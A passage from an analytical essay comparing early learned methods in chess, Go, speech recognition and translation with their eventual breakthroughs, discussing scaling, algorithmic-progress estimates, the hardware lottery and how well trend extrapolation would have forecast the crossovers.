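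The LSTM of 1997 would probably have lost to the Transformer at modern scale, but mostly because of its small memory and awkward order of computation, which later researchers could fix. For the false start in translation, the relevant comparison is with phrase-based systems rather than the Transformer, and the LSTM translators of 2014 could beat those systems without attention. As in speech, more computation and data could make the old design as good as the incumbent or slightly better, while the large margins came from new ideas.

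### How the size of the problem matters

The early Go networks learned on small boards, which further complicates the question. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much training a larger board requires. He used AlphaZero's method to train networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Perfect players exist for these sizes, so he could measure how close each network came to perfect play.

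On every board, the network played almost randomly until it had a certain amount of training, then gained about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. Between random and perfect play, a network with twice as much training as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. When the board grew by one row and one column, the network needed about 4 times as much computation to rise above random play and about 7 times as much to reach perfect play.

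If Go behaved the same way, moving from 9×9 to 19×19 would multiply the computation needed to get started by 4¹⁰, or about a million. This is only an illustration, because Hex is a different game and no one has confirmed that the pattern continues for ten more steps. But it shows how a sound method could do well on 9×9 in 1994 and still be far short of the computing power needed for the full board. Shared weights would reduce the computation somewhat, because a network could start from what it had learned on the small board.

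In Go, AlphaGo Zero relied on new network designs and tree search as well as more computation. Nobody has done a comparable rerun of the 1994 network with modern resources, so how far it could have got without these inventions is unknown.

### How much progress came from better algorithms?

Estimates for recent language models put algorithms and hardware on the same scale. They measure algorithmic progress by how much less training computation a newer method needs to match an older one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then assumed that a model's score is

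capability = k · ln(computation) + b,

where k shows how much a given recipe gains from scale and b measures the quality of the recipe. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is enormous. Depending on which family supplies k, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

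*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses more cautious figures. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of that growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly growth factor in algorithmic efficiency, while the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

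These figures suggest that new ideas and more computation have contributed about equally. But Ho and colleagues assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which they acknowledge they could not test in detail. The LSTM experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small networks, all the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they got a gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 from better balancing of network size and data, and only 2.6 from everything else. For a training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress gave about a 20-fold gain, less than the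 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same time.

The large total is uncertain because the training runs of 2023 were tens of thousands of times larger than the experiments, and changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same research but gives the total as 6,930, about twice the figure in the revised text. There is better evidence that some improvements help mainly at large scale than there is for any of these multiples.

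Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example to show how this affects the measured gain from better algorithms. A company trains a model in 2025 with 1 unit of computation, and another in 2026 with 3 units and better algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10 units to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 10/3, or about 3.3 times. If the company instead uses the new algorithms with the old budget of 1 unit, the old ones might need only 2.5 units to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The two answers are close over one year, but they can differ hugely over the twenty years of a false start because training budgets grow so much. An idea that looks nearly worthless when tested with the old budget may appear to explain all the progress when tested with the new one.

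Companies at the frontier now give algorithms more of the credit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the company's recent gains in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. If some ideas show their value only in large training runs, a field without enough computing power will be slow to find them as well as to use them.

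### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning, argued from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but then holds progress back. He concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, win in the long run.

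The results with plain digit networks and AlphaGo Zero's success without human games support Sutton's argument. In Karpathy's rerun, however, better methods removed more errors than extra data did, which is a reason not to read the lesson as "just add computation". Hardly any of those methods contained knowledge about digits. The Transformer also fits Sutton's argument, since it is a general method whose main advantage over the LSTM is better use of computation. His essay leaves plenty of room for new ideas, provided they are about how to learn or search.

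The lesson is much less useful for judging when a method will win. In 1995, alpha-beta search was also a general method that improved with every faster computer, and Sutton himself uses Deep Blue as an example. Gaussian speech recognizers learned from data, and laboratories could easily train them on many machines. Someone following the lesson in 1995 could reasonably have backed the established methods in chess and speech, and would have been right for fifteen years or more.

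Sara Hooker argued instead in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Neural networks, which had to wait for graphics processors, are among her main examples.

Much of the evidence supports her view. LSTMs struggled partly because they were poorly suited to graphics processors, and changing the order of their calculations made them competitive again. Stockfish's developers also matched their method to the hardware, but they chose a network that runs well on ordinary processors. Hardware cannot explain the whole gap between LSTMs and Transformers, though, because Gundlach's team measured the gap in operations rather than hours.

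The digit experiment gives a rough idea of how long the lottery delayed learned methods. The graphics card made computation 40 times faster, on top of a speedup of at least 20 times from a decade of faster ordinary processors. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, the rate given in *From AGI to ASI*, a factor of 40 is worth about nine years. Without graphics processors the crossovers would probably have come later still, and with suitable chips in the 1990s some might have come several years earlier. But nine years is only about half of the delay in speech or translation, and the rest would have happened on any kind of chip.

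### What a rerun cannot recreate

Everyone who reruns an old method knows things the original researchers did not. Karpathy chose a network he knew was an ancestor of modern ones, and he could guess what the 1989 paper must have meant where it was unclear about the starting weights. Gundlach's team removed dropout from their LSTM, which lowered its error from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test, and compared one layer with two before settling on one. Sennrich and Zhang's success with small collections of text also depended on later tuning and training methods.

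Modern tests can also underrate an old network, because researchers may have forgotten, or never learned, how to train it well at a large size. They have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, and accept that better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

The choice of what to rerun matters even more. People revive designs with famous descendants, so the reruns leave out methods that looked just as promising in 1995 but led nowhere. A laboratory given 2010 computers in 1995 would have had to choose among all the promising methods, with no way of knowing which deserved months of training.

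Access to the hardware did not settle that choice. Graphics cards had been fairly easy to program since 2007, yet in 2010 Cireşan and colleagues were still asking why there was no literature on training really big plain networks on MNIST. Part of their answer was that deep networks had not seemed to work any better than shallow ones.

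## What separated the false starts from the real crossovers?

A laboratory choosing among promising methods in 1995 had little to go on except their early results. To see whether those results showed signs of trouble, we can compare the false starts with three learned methods that quickly took over their fields: TD-Gammon, the statistical speech recognizers that displaced hand-written rules in the 1980s, and AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012.

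### Statistical speech recognition and AlexNet

Many early speech recognizers relied on expert knowledge of phonetics. *Speech Recognition by Machine* (Anusuya and Katti, 2009) describes how experts wrote rules for telling sounds apart by studying spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency.

The statistical alternative reached Carnegie Mellon University in 1974 with Dragon, an early HMM recognizer. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, against 69% for Hearsay-I, the university's earlier system, which had separate modules for phonetics, grammar and meaning. Dragon was also five to ten times slower. IBM had begun work on speech in 1972. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that his group at IBM aimed to recognize a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly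 real time and managed it by 1984, though users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. ARPA began a new speech programme that year, and HMMs soon proved superior to the other approaches, according to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*. By the early 1990s dozens of laboratories used them, and the programme's word error rates had fallen by a factor of five in five years.

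AlexNet's victory was more sudden. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's first five guesses. Conventional programs described small patches of each image with hand-designed features, then trained a classifier on those descriptions. The best had error rates of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in both 2011 and 2012. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, or 16.4% without extra training images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Training took about six days on two graphics cards. A year later most of the leading entries were convolutional networks, and the winner's error rate was below 12%.

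### Six signs

The table compares the quick winners and the false starts on six possible signs of a real takeover. Each row describes the method around the date given, and "not tested" means nobody published a suitable comparison at the time.

| Method | Parity on the full task | Parity at equal cost | Gains continue with scale | Incumbent stalled | Replaced the whole system | Repeated elsewhere |
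|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick winners** | | | | | | |
| HMM speech recognition, mid-1980s | yes | unclear | yes | unclear | yes | yes |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly | in backgammon only |
| AlexNet, 2012 | yes | not tested | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **False starts** | | | | | | |
| Speech hybrids, 1995 | nearly | in use, not in training | yes | no | no | yes |
| Go network, 1994 | no | not tested | not tested | partly | mostly | partly |
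| NeuroChess, 1995 | no | no | not tested | no | no | no |
| Neural translation, 1997 | no | not tested | not tested | no | yes | on toy tasks only |

Some entries are judgement calls. TD-Gammon and the Go network count as having replaced "mostly" everything because they looked only a move or two ahead, so nearly all their playing strength came from the network. In translation, the incumbent counts as still improving because statistical systems were gaining on the rule-based ones.

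### Signs that separated the groups

The best way to tell the real crossovers from the false starts is whether the learned method matched the established one on the full task. All three methods that won quickly had at least matched it on a test the field took seriously. Among the false starts, only the speech hybrids came close.

Reduced tasks can mislead because they may leave out what the established method does well. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) collected the lowest published error rates on several collections of recordings. For isolated letters of the alphabet, the lowest was 5%, achieved by a neural network. But a letter spoken alone has no neighbouring words, so an HMM system gains little from its detailed models of context and word order. Lippmann also warned that recognizers tuned for one collection generally did worse on others. The Go network of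 1994 had a similar advantage, since its opponent, Many Faces, played with almost no lookahead.

The size of the lead also mattered, though the table does not show it. AlexNet made 42% fewer errors than the best conventional entry. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that adding a neural network to an HMM recognizer in the early 1990s cut errors by 10% to 20%. Using separate models for the same phone in different contexts had roughly halved the error rate, according to the same review, and so had adding measurements of how quickly the spectrum was changing. Speech researchers had therefore gained much more from improving their HMMs than they could expect from adding a network.

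Slow progress in the existing method is a useful sign too, but a less reliable one, because it helps any rival method, not just a learned one. The best hand-written backgammon program dated from the 1970s, and conventional image recognition had improved by only about two percentage points in two years. HMM recognizers and chess programs, by contrast, were improving quickly when neural networks challenged them. Go is the exception. Its hand-built programs were weak and by the early 2000s were improving slowly, but Monte Carlo tree search overtook them before neural networks did.

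It was also hard to tell at the time whether an incumbent had stalled. On the Resource Management sentences, HMM recognizers made half as many errors when they had four times as much training speech. But on the Wall Street Journal task, doubling the training speech made no significant difference. The review suggested, correctly, that more data might require more complex models, but in 1993 someone could also have taken the second result as evidence that HMMs were reaching their limit. Gaussian recognizers were still improving ten years later. On one set of telephone conversations, the best error rate fell from 20.4% in 2003 to 16.1% in 2004, with the help of about ten times as much training data.

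### Signs that failed

Performance with equal computation was decisive in chess, where a slow evaluation function leaves less time for search, but not in the other fields. A program that labels photographs gains much less from finishing early, so AlexNet's need for graphics cards did not count heavily against it. IBM was even drawn to speech recognition because it would need so much computing. Jelinek recalls that somebody suggested it for that reason, as the company feared computers would become fast enough for customers to stop wanting better ones.

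Replacing the whole system does not separate the groups either. The translation systems of 1997 replaced everything and never got beyond toy tasks. The deep speech networks of 2011 and Stockfish's neural evaluation function each replaced one component and won quickly, because their developers could keep everything else that worked. A new component is at a disadvantage in a system tuned to the old one, as Bourlard and his colleagues had pointed out, but a large enough improvement can evidently outweigh that.

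All three quick winners kept improving with larger networks and more data. But so did the speech hybrids, which were a false start, and nobody ran the experiments needed to check the other false starts. These gains also don't show how long further gains will take. AlexNet's developers could try a larger network within weeks, while the speech researchers would have waited about 12 weeks for the next doubling of network and data. Training time alone is not a good test, though. TD-Gammon 1.0 trained for more than a month, but by then it was already the best backgammon program and did not need to grow further.

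TD-Gammon also shows that good scaling in one field may not carry over to another. In chess, running a network left less time for search, so the network first had to make up for the lost depth. Nobody in the 1990s had enough computing power to find out how large such a network would have to be.

Replication by other groups does not distinguish real crossovers from false starts, because several laboratories had success with speech hybrids. Success on other tasks is more useful for predicting how widely a method will spread. HMMs worked for many languages and kinds of speech, and convolutional networks soon did well at locating objects in photographs as well as naming them. TD-Gammon's method did not spread to other tasks like this, but the leading backgammon programs still adopted it.

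A reader could have checked three of the six signs as soon as the first papers appeared. The papers described the test and which parts of the system were new, and they often gave running times. The other three took longer to check. Robinson and colleagues did not publish their scaling experiments with speech networks until 2000, and other groups repeated AlexNet's success only when the crossover was already under way. Judging whether the incumbent had stalled partly meant guessing about the future.

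### ABBOT in 1995 and Dragon in 1977

ABBOT would have done well on most of these signs at the end of 1995. It had come out slightly ahead in SQALE while using a fraction of the computing time, other laboratories had built successful hybrids, and larger networks were making fewer errors. But within two years it had fallen far behind the HMM system from the same university department.

Under SQALE's rules, every system in the British English part trained on the same small set of recordings, so the test could not show how much the HMM systems would gain from more data. A test of the full task should let the incumbent use all the data it would have in practice. Someone reading the rules in 1995 could have seen this limitation, but not how much harder the next ARPA tests would be.

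Dragon looked much less promising in 1977 than ABBOT did in 1995. Dragon's successor at Carnegie Mellon, Harpy, kept the idea of putting all permitted sentences into one large network of states, but dropped the probabilities of moving between them. Harpy also saved time by following only the paths that scored close to the best one. On a task with 1,011 words, it misunderstood 5% of requests, compared with 16% for Hearsay-II, the successor to Hearsay-I. Reddy noted that later systems did not use Dragon's Markov model. At that point, Dragon's row would have had a "no" under parity on the full task, parity at equal cost and a stalled incumbent.

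Jelinek recalls Dragon as clearly the best recognizer in ARPA's 1970s programme. That does not fit Reddy's figures from the time, though Harpy did owe much of its design to Dragon. The programme allowed a very restricted grammar, which made the probabilities less important than they would be in ordinary speech. IBM, which was not competing, could keep developing the statistical approach until it worked on sentences from real correspondence.

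About twelve years passed between Dragon's first demonstration and the general acceptance of HMMs, so by that count statistical speech recognition was itself a false start. It was a quick winner only if we count from the early 1980s, when more laboratories began to try it.

AlexNet is also hard to classify. LeCun's convolutional digit network dates from 1989, and banks used such networks to read cheques in the 1990s. But convolutional networks took more than twenty years from 1989 to become dominant in general image recognition. If we count from 1989, they were a false start that ended with AlexNet. The two groups in the table therefore differ partly in how developed each method was when people noticed it.

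In speech recognition, the same method can be compared in 1995 and 2011. Both times, the network replaced one component, several groups had good results and the Gaussian systems still benefited from more data. Larger networks also continued to improve. The big differences were the size of the network's lead and the difficulty of training. In 1995 the hybrid systems performed about as well as the Gaussian ones, while in 2011 the deep network made a third fewer errors on its main test. By then, graphics processors had made networks of that size practical to train.

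### The missing cases

Seven cases are very few for testing six signs. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each entry in the table was "yes" or "no." A particular sign would have a 1 in 128 chance of being "yes" for all three quick winners and "no" for all four false starts. The chance that at least one of the six signs would separate the groups perfectly is about 5%. But if two of each sign's seven entries are vague enough to count either way, only five have to match, and the chance rises to about 17%. The real entries are also less independent than coin tosses, because the Go and chess projects both started from TD-Gammon.

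Hindsight also makes it easy to read "nearly" as a failure for ABBOT and "unclear" as harmless for HMMs. A fairer test would be to have people fill in the table from papers of the time, without knowing which methods had won.

The most serious gap in this comparison is that it leaves out methods that looked promising and never came back, such as segmental speech models. A hidden Markov model (HMM) scores a recording slice by slice, while a segmental model scores a whole phone at once, so it can account for how long the phone lasts and how its slices are related. Trying every way of dividing the recording into phones took too much computing, so researchers used an HMM recognizer to generate its 100 best sentences, each already divided into phones, and used the segmental model to help choose among them.

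*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that segmental models had cut errors by up to 20% and neural networks by 10% to 20%. It attributes the small gains from both to a lack of computing power. One kind of segmental model was itself a neural network. Segmental models never became the basis of the leading recognizers, though researchers returned to them several times, including in the 2010s.

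A row for segmental models would look much like the one for speech hybrids. They had worked with vocabularies of up to 5,000 words, needed more computation than an HMM alone and added a component to an incumbent that was still improving. Fewer groups had tried them, and their gains from scale were largely untested. In 1993 it was reasonable to say that both methods lacked only computing power, but more computing power rescued only the hybrids. With the new row added, parity on the full task would still be the best sign of a quick win, but the table would show that the six signs give little help in distinguishing a method that will return in twenty years from one that will not.

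Leaving out failures can also make a sign look more reliable than it is. Suppose that of 100 promising methods, five win quickly, five win decades later and 90 disappear. All five quick winners reach parity on the full task, as do 15 of the methods that disappear, but none of the late winners does. In a table of only the ten winners, parity would perfectly predict a quick win. Across all 100 methods, only five of the 20 that reached parity won quickly, or 25%.

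Nobody has a complete list of the methods that looked promising in the 1990s, and even a complete list would need revising, because a method that seems to have failed can later succeed. Jelinek reports that IBM submitted its first statistical translation results to a conference in 1988. An anonymous reviewer replied that researchers had recognized the approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science." At the time, statistical translation would have been an obvious choice for a list of methods that never came back.

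## What would extrapolated trends have predicted at the time?

A forecaster in the 1990s could have fitted a curve to the published scores and extended it to estimate when the challenger would catch up. A hindcast tests how well that would have worked, by making a forecast now from only the data available at a chosen past date and checking it against what happened. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used hindcasts to test forecasts for 53 technologies.

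A fair hindcast uses only results from before a date chosen in advance. It specifies the metric and the curve, and gives a range of dates to compare with the outcome. Each field here has two hindcasts, one from the height of its promise and one from about three years before the crossover. The early hindcast can produce a false alarm, meaning a takeover forecast far too soon, and the late one can miss the approaching crossover.

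The choice of metric matters as much as the curve. Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress that is slowing by one measure is always speeding up by another. For example, each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines but adds a roughly constant amount to its rating.

### Chess

NeuroChess offers the fullest example, because Thrun published its wins against GNU-Chess at several stages of training. Both programs searched two plies. The last column of the table counts only the games since the previous row. (The first row's block starts at game 200.)

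| Games so far | Wins so far | Share won | Share won in the latest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| 1,500 | 135 | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2,000 | 215 | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| 2,400 | 316 | 13.2% | 25.3% |

A share of wins cannot rise above 100%, so a straight line through the percentages would eventually give nonsense. A common remedy is to fit the log-odds instead:

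ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln n,

where p is the share won and n is the number of training games. Parity, p = 0.5, corresponds to log-odds of zero.

The log-odds rise from −3.62 at 500 games to −1.89 at 2,400, while ln n rises from 6.21 to 7.78, so the slope b is 1.73 / 1.57, or about 1.1. At that slope, ln n has to rise by another 1.7 for the log-odds to reach zero, which multiplies the number of games by about 5.5. The forecast is therefore parity at about 13,000 games.

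Starting the fit at 1,000 games, which leaves out one early point, lowers the slope to 0.56 and moves predicted parity from 13,000 games to about 70,000. The longest run Thrun mentions took two weeks. If 2,400 games took that long, 13,000 would have taken 11 weeks and 70,000 more than a year.

The totals also include games that the network played when it knew almost nothing. A line through the five blocks in the last column, using the middle of each block as n, reaches parity at about 8,000 games, and a line through only the last three blocks reaches it at about 4,000. Thrun's wording could also describe a fresh test at each stage, in which case the totals would be the right numbers to use. Draws add uncertainty, because two equal programs that draw a third of their games each win only a third. So the same experiment supports forecasts of parity at anywhere from about 4,000 to 70,000 games.

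Early scores could even mislead researchers about which version of the program to continue with. After 500 games, the network trained without the chess model had won 35, and the version with it had won 13. By 2,400 games, the version with the model led 316 to 239.

None of these forecasts accounts for the network being about a hundred times slower than GNU-Chess's evaluation function. In the published test closest to a timed game, GNU-Chess searched four plies and NeuroChess searched two. NeuroChess won one of the first 1,000 games and 11 of all 2,400. The same kind of line fitted to these results reaches parity near 53,000 games, but eleven wins are too few for a reliable fit. If NeuroChess had won three of the first 1,000 games instead of one, with the same final total, the line would have reached parity after more than 150 million games.

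The programs that a learned method had to beat were also improving. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades. At that rate, a program that equalled the best of 1995 would have been about 1,100 points behind the best of 2017, and its expected score against that program would have been about one point in 560 games. The forecast of parity at two plies might have been correct, but it did not imply that learned methods would take over.

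By late 2014, three years before AlphaZero, forecasters still had no series of neural results to extrapolate, because the learning programs had played different opponents under different conditions. Conventional programs did have a long record, and *the new chess world champion* (2014) reports that each doubling of speed was by then worth about 30 Elo points, down from an estimated 50 ten years earlier. A forecaster could have predicted from this that conventional programs would improve more slowly, but nothing in the record pointed to a network winning in 2017, so the late hindcast is a miss.

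### Speech recognition

Speech has more dated scores than any other field here, but the tests kept changing. The table shows the word error rates of hybrid and pure HMM systems on the same test, and the last column gives the hybrid's rate divided by the HMM's.

| Test | Hybrid (%) | HMM (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management with grammar, about 1992 (mean of three sets) | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
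| Newspaper sentences, close microphone, November 1995 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Broadcast news, practice recordings, 1996 | 37.5 | 29.4 | 1.3 |
| Broadcast news, 1997 | 27.2 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| Switchboard telephone speech, 2011 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 0.7 |

The 1995 row combines ABBOT's official score, from Kershaw and colleagues, with the best HMM score in Lippmann's survey. ABBOT made nearly twice as many errors as the best HMM system in the same year that it came out slightly ahead in SQALE, the European comparison. In spring 1996, a forecaster who trusted SQALE would have said that the hybrids had caught up, while one who extended the line from the 1992 ratio through the 1995 ratio would have said that they were falling further behind and would never win. Both forecasts rest on too few data points, and the second also compares ratios from two different tasks.

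Small differences between systems were often just noise. In Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues' *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, the gap between the French laboratory with the lowest error rate and Cambridge's HTK was not statistically significant. The main newspaper test had only ten speakers. Three of them spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, while the others ranged from about 115 to 145, and the 11 systems tested had unusually high error rates on these three. One more fast speaker could have made it look as if the whole field had a bad year.

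The established systems had a clearer trend, but extrapolating it would have predicted too much progress. On Switchboard, Lippmann reports that error rates fell from about 67% in 1994 to roughly 40% in 1996. At the same proportional decline each year, they would have fallen to about 5% in 2004 and reached the 4% error rate of human transcribers in about 2005. In 2004, the best rate on one set of telephone conversations was 16.1%. Error rates on a new task often fall quickly at first, as laboratories get more training data and adapt their methods to the task. On Resource Management, they had dropped from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years.

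On broadcast news, a hybrid would have had to improve faster than the HMM systems to catch up. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate fell 17%, from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. If it had kept falling by 17% a year for five years, the hybrid ABBOT would have had to cut its own error rate by 25% a year to match it by the end of that period.

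In 2000 a forecaster could at last use a measured relationship between computing and error. Robinson and colleagues had just found that doubling both the size of the network and the amount of training speech cut the error rate from 27.2% to 25.4%. At that pace, the hybrids would need nearly seven more doublings to match HTK's 15.9% from 1997. Each one quadruples the computation, so they would need almost 14 doublings of computing power. If computing power doubled every 18 months, that would take until about 2020. Matching the 13.5% reached in 1998 would take until about 2028.

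The crossover came in 2011. Graphics processors gave a speed-up of up to 70 times, which equals about nine years of progress at the same rate of doubling. Subtracting those nine years from the forecast of 2020 gives about 2011. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out depth, which accounted for most of the winning margin, and uses a target that the HMM systems soon passed.

At the end of 2008, three years before the crossover, there were no recent large-vocabulary scores that could have shown the networks catching up. Forecasters could, however, extrapolate the established systems' gains from more training speech. Grace describes a 2003 calculation in which Roger Moore, a speech researcher, plotted word error against the logarithm of hours of training speech and extended straight lines through the results. The lines reached zero errors at 600,000 to 10 million hours, depending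 on the method and data. Leading recognizers now train on up to millions of hours and still make mistakes. Moore's straight lines had to reach zero eventually, but errors would never reach zero if each doubling of data removed the same proportion of them.

Grace also reports that in 2012 Moore thought progress was slowing and that error rates in conversational speech were approaching a floor between 20% and 50%. The year before, Microsoft's deep network had reached 18.5% on one test set, which was already below that range.

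### Go

The early neural results in Go give two data points, both on the 9×9 board. In 1994 Schraudolph and colleagues' network beat Many Faces at skill level 2 or 3 out of 20, and in 1996 NeuroGo matched it at level 8. A straight line through these points rises about three levels a year and reaches level 20 in 2000 or 2001. As a prediction of when a network would match Many Faces at full strength, this may not be far off, since by 2003 Enzenberger rated NeuroGo as comparable to a 13-kyu program, the grade Many Faces had held ten years earlier. As a prediction of when networks would take over Go, it was about 15 years too early.

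The data for Go programs in general cover more years. Before 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup each year could challenge trainee professionals for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Grace estimates that the record handicap fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. According to computer-go.info, it was 11 stones at the end of 1997. At a gain of three-quarters of a stone to one stone a year, programs would have stopped needing a handicap against the trainees between 2008 and 2012. Zen reached 6 dan, the level usually assumed for the trainees, in fast online games in 2012.

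A forecaster at the end of 2003 would have done much worse. The 1997 games suggested a grade of about 6 kyu, but the champion program of 2000 seemed weaker than 8 kyu, and there had been no sign of rapid improvement since. According to computer-go.info, faster processors barely helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. A line through these results is flat or falling, so it never reaches professional level. The grades were also doubtful. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites Fotland's warning that data from before programs played on the KGS server are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

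At the end of 2013, the same simple extrapolation would have predicted almost exactly when a Go program would beat a top professional. Earlier that year, Grace had published her estimate that programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades, and Zen's rating on KGS had risen at nearly that pace since 2009. Zen had beaten Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in 2012. At three-quarters of a stone to one stone a year, a program would play a top professional on equal terms in 2016 or 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

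Another extrapolation, in *the new chess world champion*, multiplied the difference in depth between Go and chess (roughly, how many levels of skill each game has) by nine years per level, giving Go a cushion of 99 years. The post warned against relying on this estimate because chess programs had also gained from better algorithms. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, written before AlphaGo's victories, described Go programs as "getting close" to superhuman, based on Grace's graph.

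A forecaster could have correctly predicted that programs would beat professionals in 2016 without foreseeing that a neural network would do it, because all the recent gains came from Monte Carlo tree search. Meanwhile, networks' accuracy in predicting expert moves rose from 25% in 2003 to between 34.6% and 37% in 2008. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 46% to 51% for the end of 2014, below the actual figure of 55%. Even with an accurate projection, nobody yet knew how much accuracy a network needed to play well.

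### Translation

For translation in 1997, there is no data to fit a trend to. Castaño and colleagues counted the sentences that their network translated exactly as expected. This works for describing a small dark triangle, which has only one natural wording, but makes little sense for a newspaper article, which two good translators would word differently. BLEU, which gives credit for partial overlap, appeared in 2002. Before that, people judged commercial and statistical systems in several ways, but neither of the 1997 neural translators took part in such a comparison.

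By the end of 2012, phrase-based translation systems had many BLEU scores to extrapolate from, but systems that translated from sentence vectors had none. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who recalled a job candidate in machine translation presenting a score of 0.37 against competitors' 0.35. Davis was unimpressed until a colleague told him that a gain of 0.02, or two points on the 0-to-100 scale, was really hard to get. He expected steadily diminishing returns. By 2016, Google's neural system scored about four points higher than the best phrase-based result on the English–French test.

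Grace wrote in 2013 that machine learning in many areas was making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy. She warned that percentages might be the wrong measure, since a point gained near the top of the scale can matter more than one gained lower down. Still, someone who relied on those curves would have expected little further progress just before neural networks took over translation.

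### Why short records fail

Farmer and Lafond's work helps to show how much of this failure was unavoidable. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error of the forecast, divided by K², is

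(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The term τ²/m comes from errors in the estimated slope, which grow in proportion to the horizon. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate. Taking the square root gives the typical error in units of K.

| Yearly changes on record | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
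| 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The formula gives no finite answer with three or fewer yearly changes. ABBOT had entered three annual newspaper tests by the end of 1995, which gives two yearly changes. NeuroChess, the Go network and the neural translators had no annual record.

The same model gives the probability that one technology will have overtaken another by a given year. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar panels start at three times the price of a rival whose price stays flat on average. Solar prices fall by about 10% a year, so solar is expected to become cheaper than its rival after 11 years, but the probability that it has done so rises only gradually around that date.

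Applied to speech, the model shows that a short record could not settle which method would be ahead even ten or twenty years later. Suppose a hybrid makes 1.9 times as many errors as the best HMM system, and its error rate falls faster by five percentage points a year on a logarithmic scale. The expected crossing is then almost 13 years away. Suppose also that both systems have five yearly changes on record and typical shocks of 16%, the size Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for a technology improving as fast as the best broadcast news recognizers did in 1998. The probability that the hybrid is ahead would then be 29% after five years, 45% after ten and 56% after twenty. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the 16% as known and the shocks as independent.

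Farmer and Lafond's squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. Their data are mostly costs of chemicals, energy and hardware, and they left out the 13 of 66 technologies that were not clearly improving. A method that might stall for fifteen years is probably harder to forecast than the technologies they kept.

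Fitting a second kind of curve offers limited protection against a bad forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Two methods can agree simply because both rely on the conditions behind the old trend continuing.

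### The opposite error

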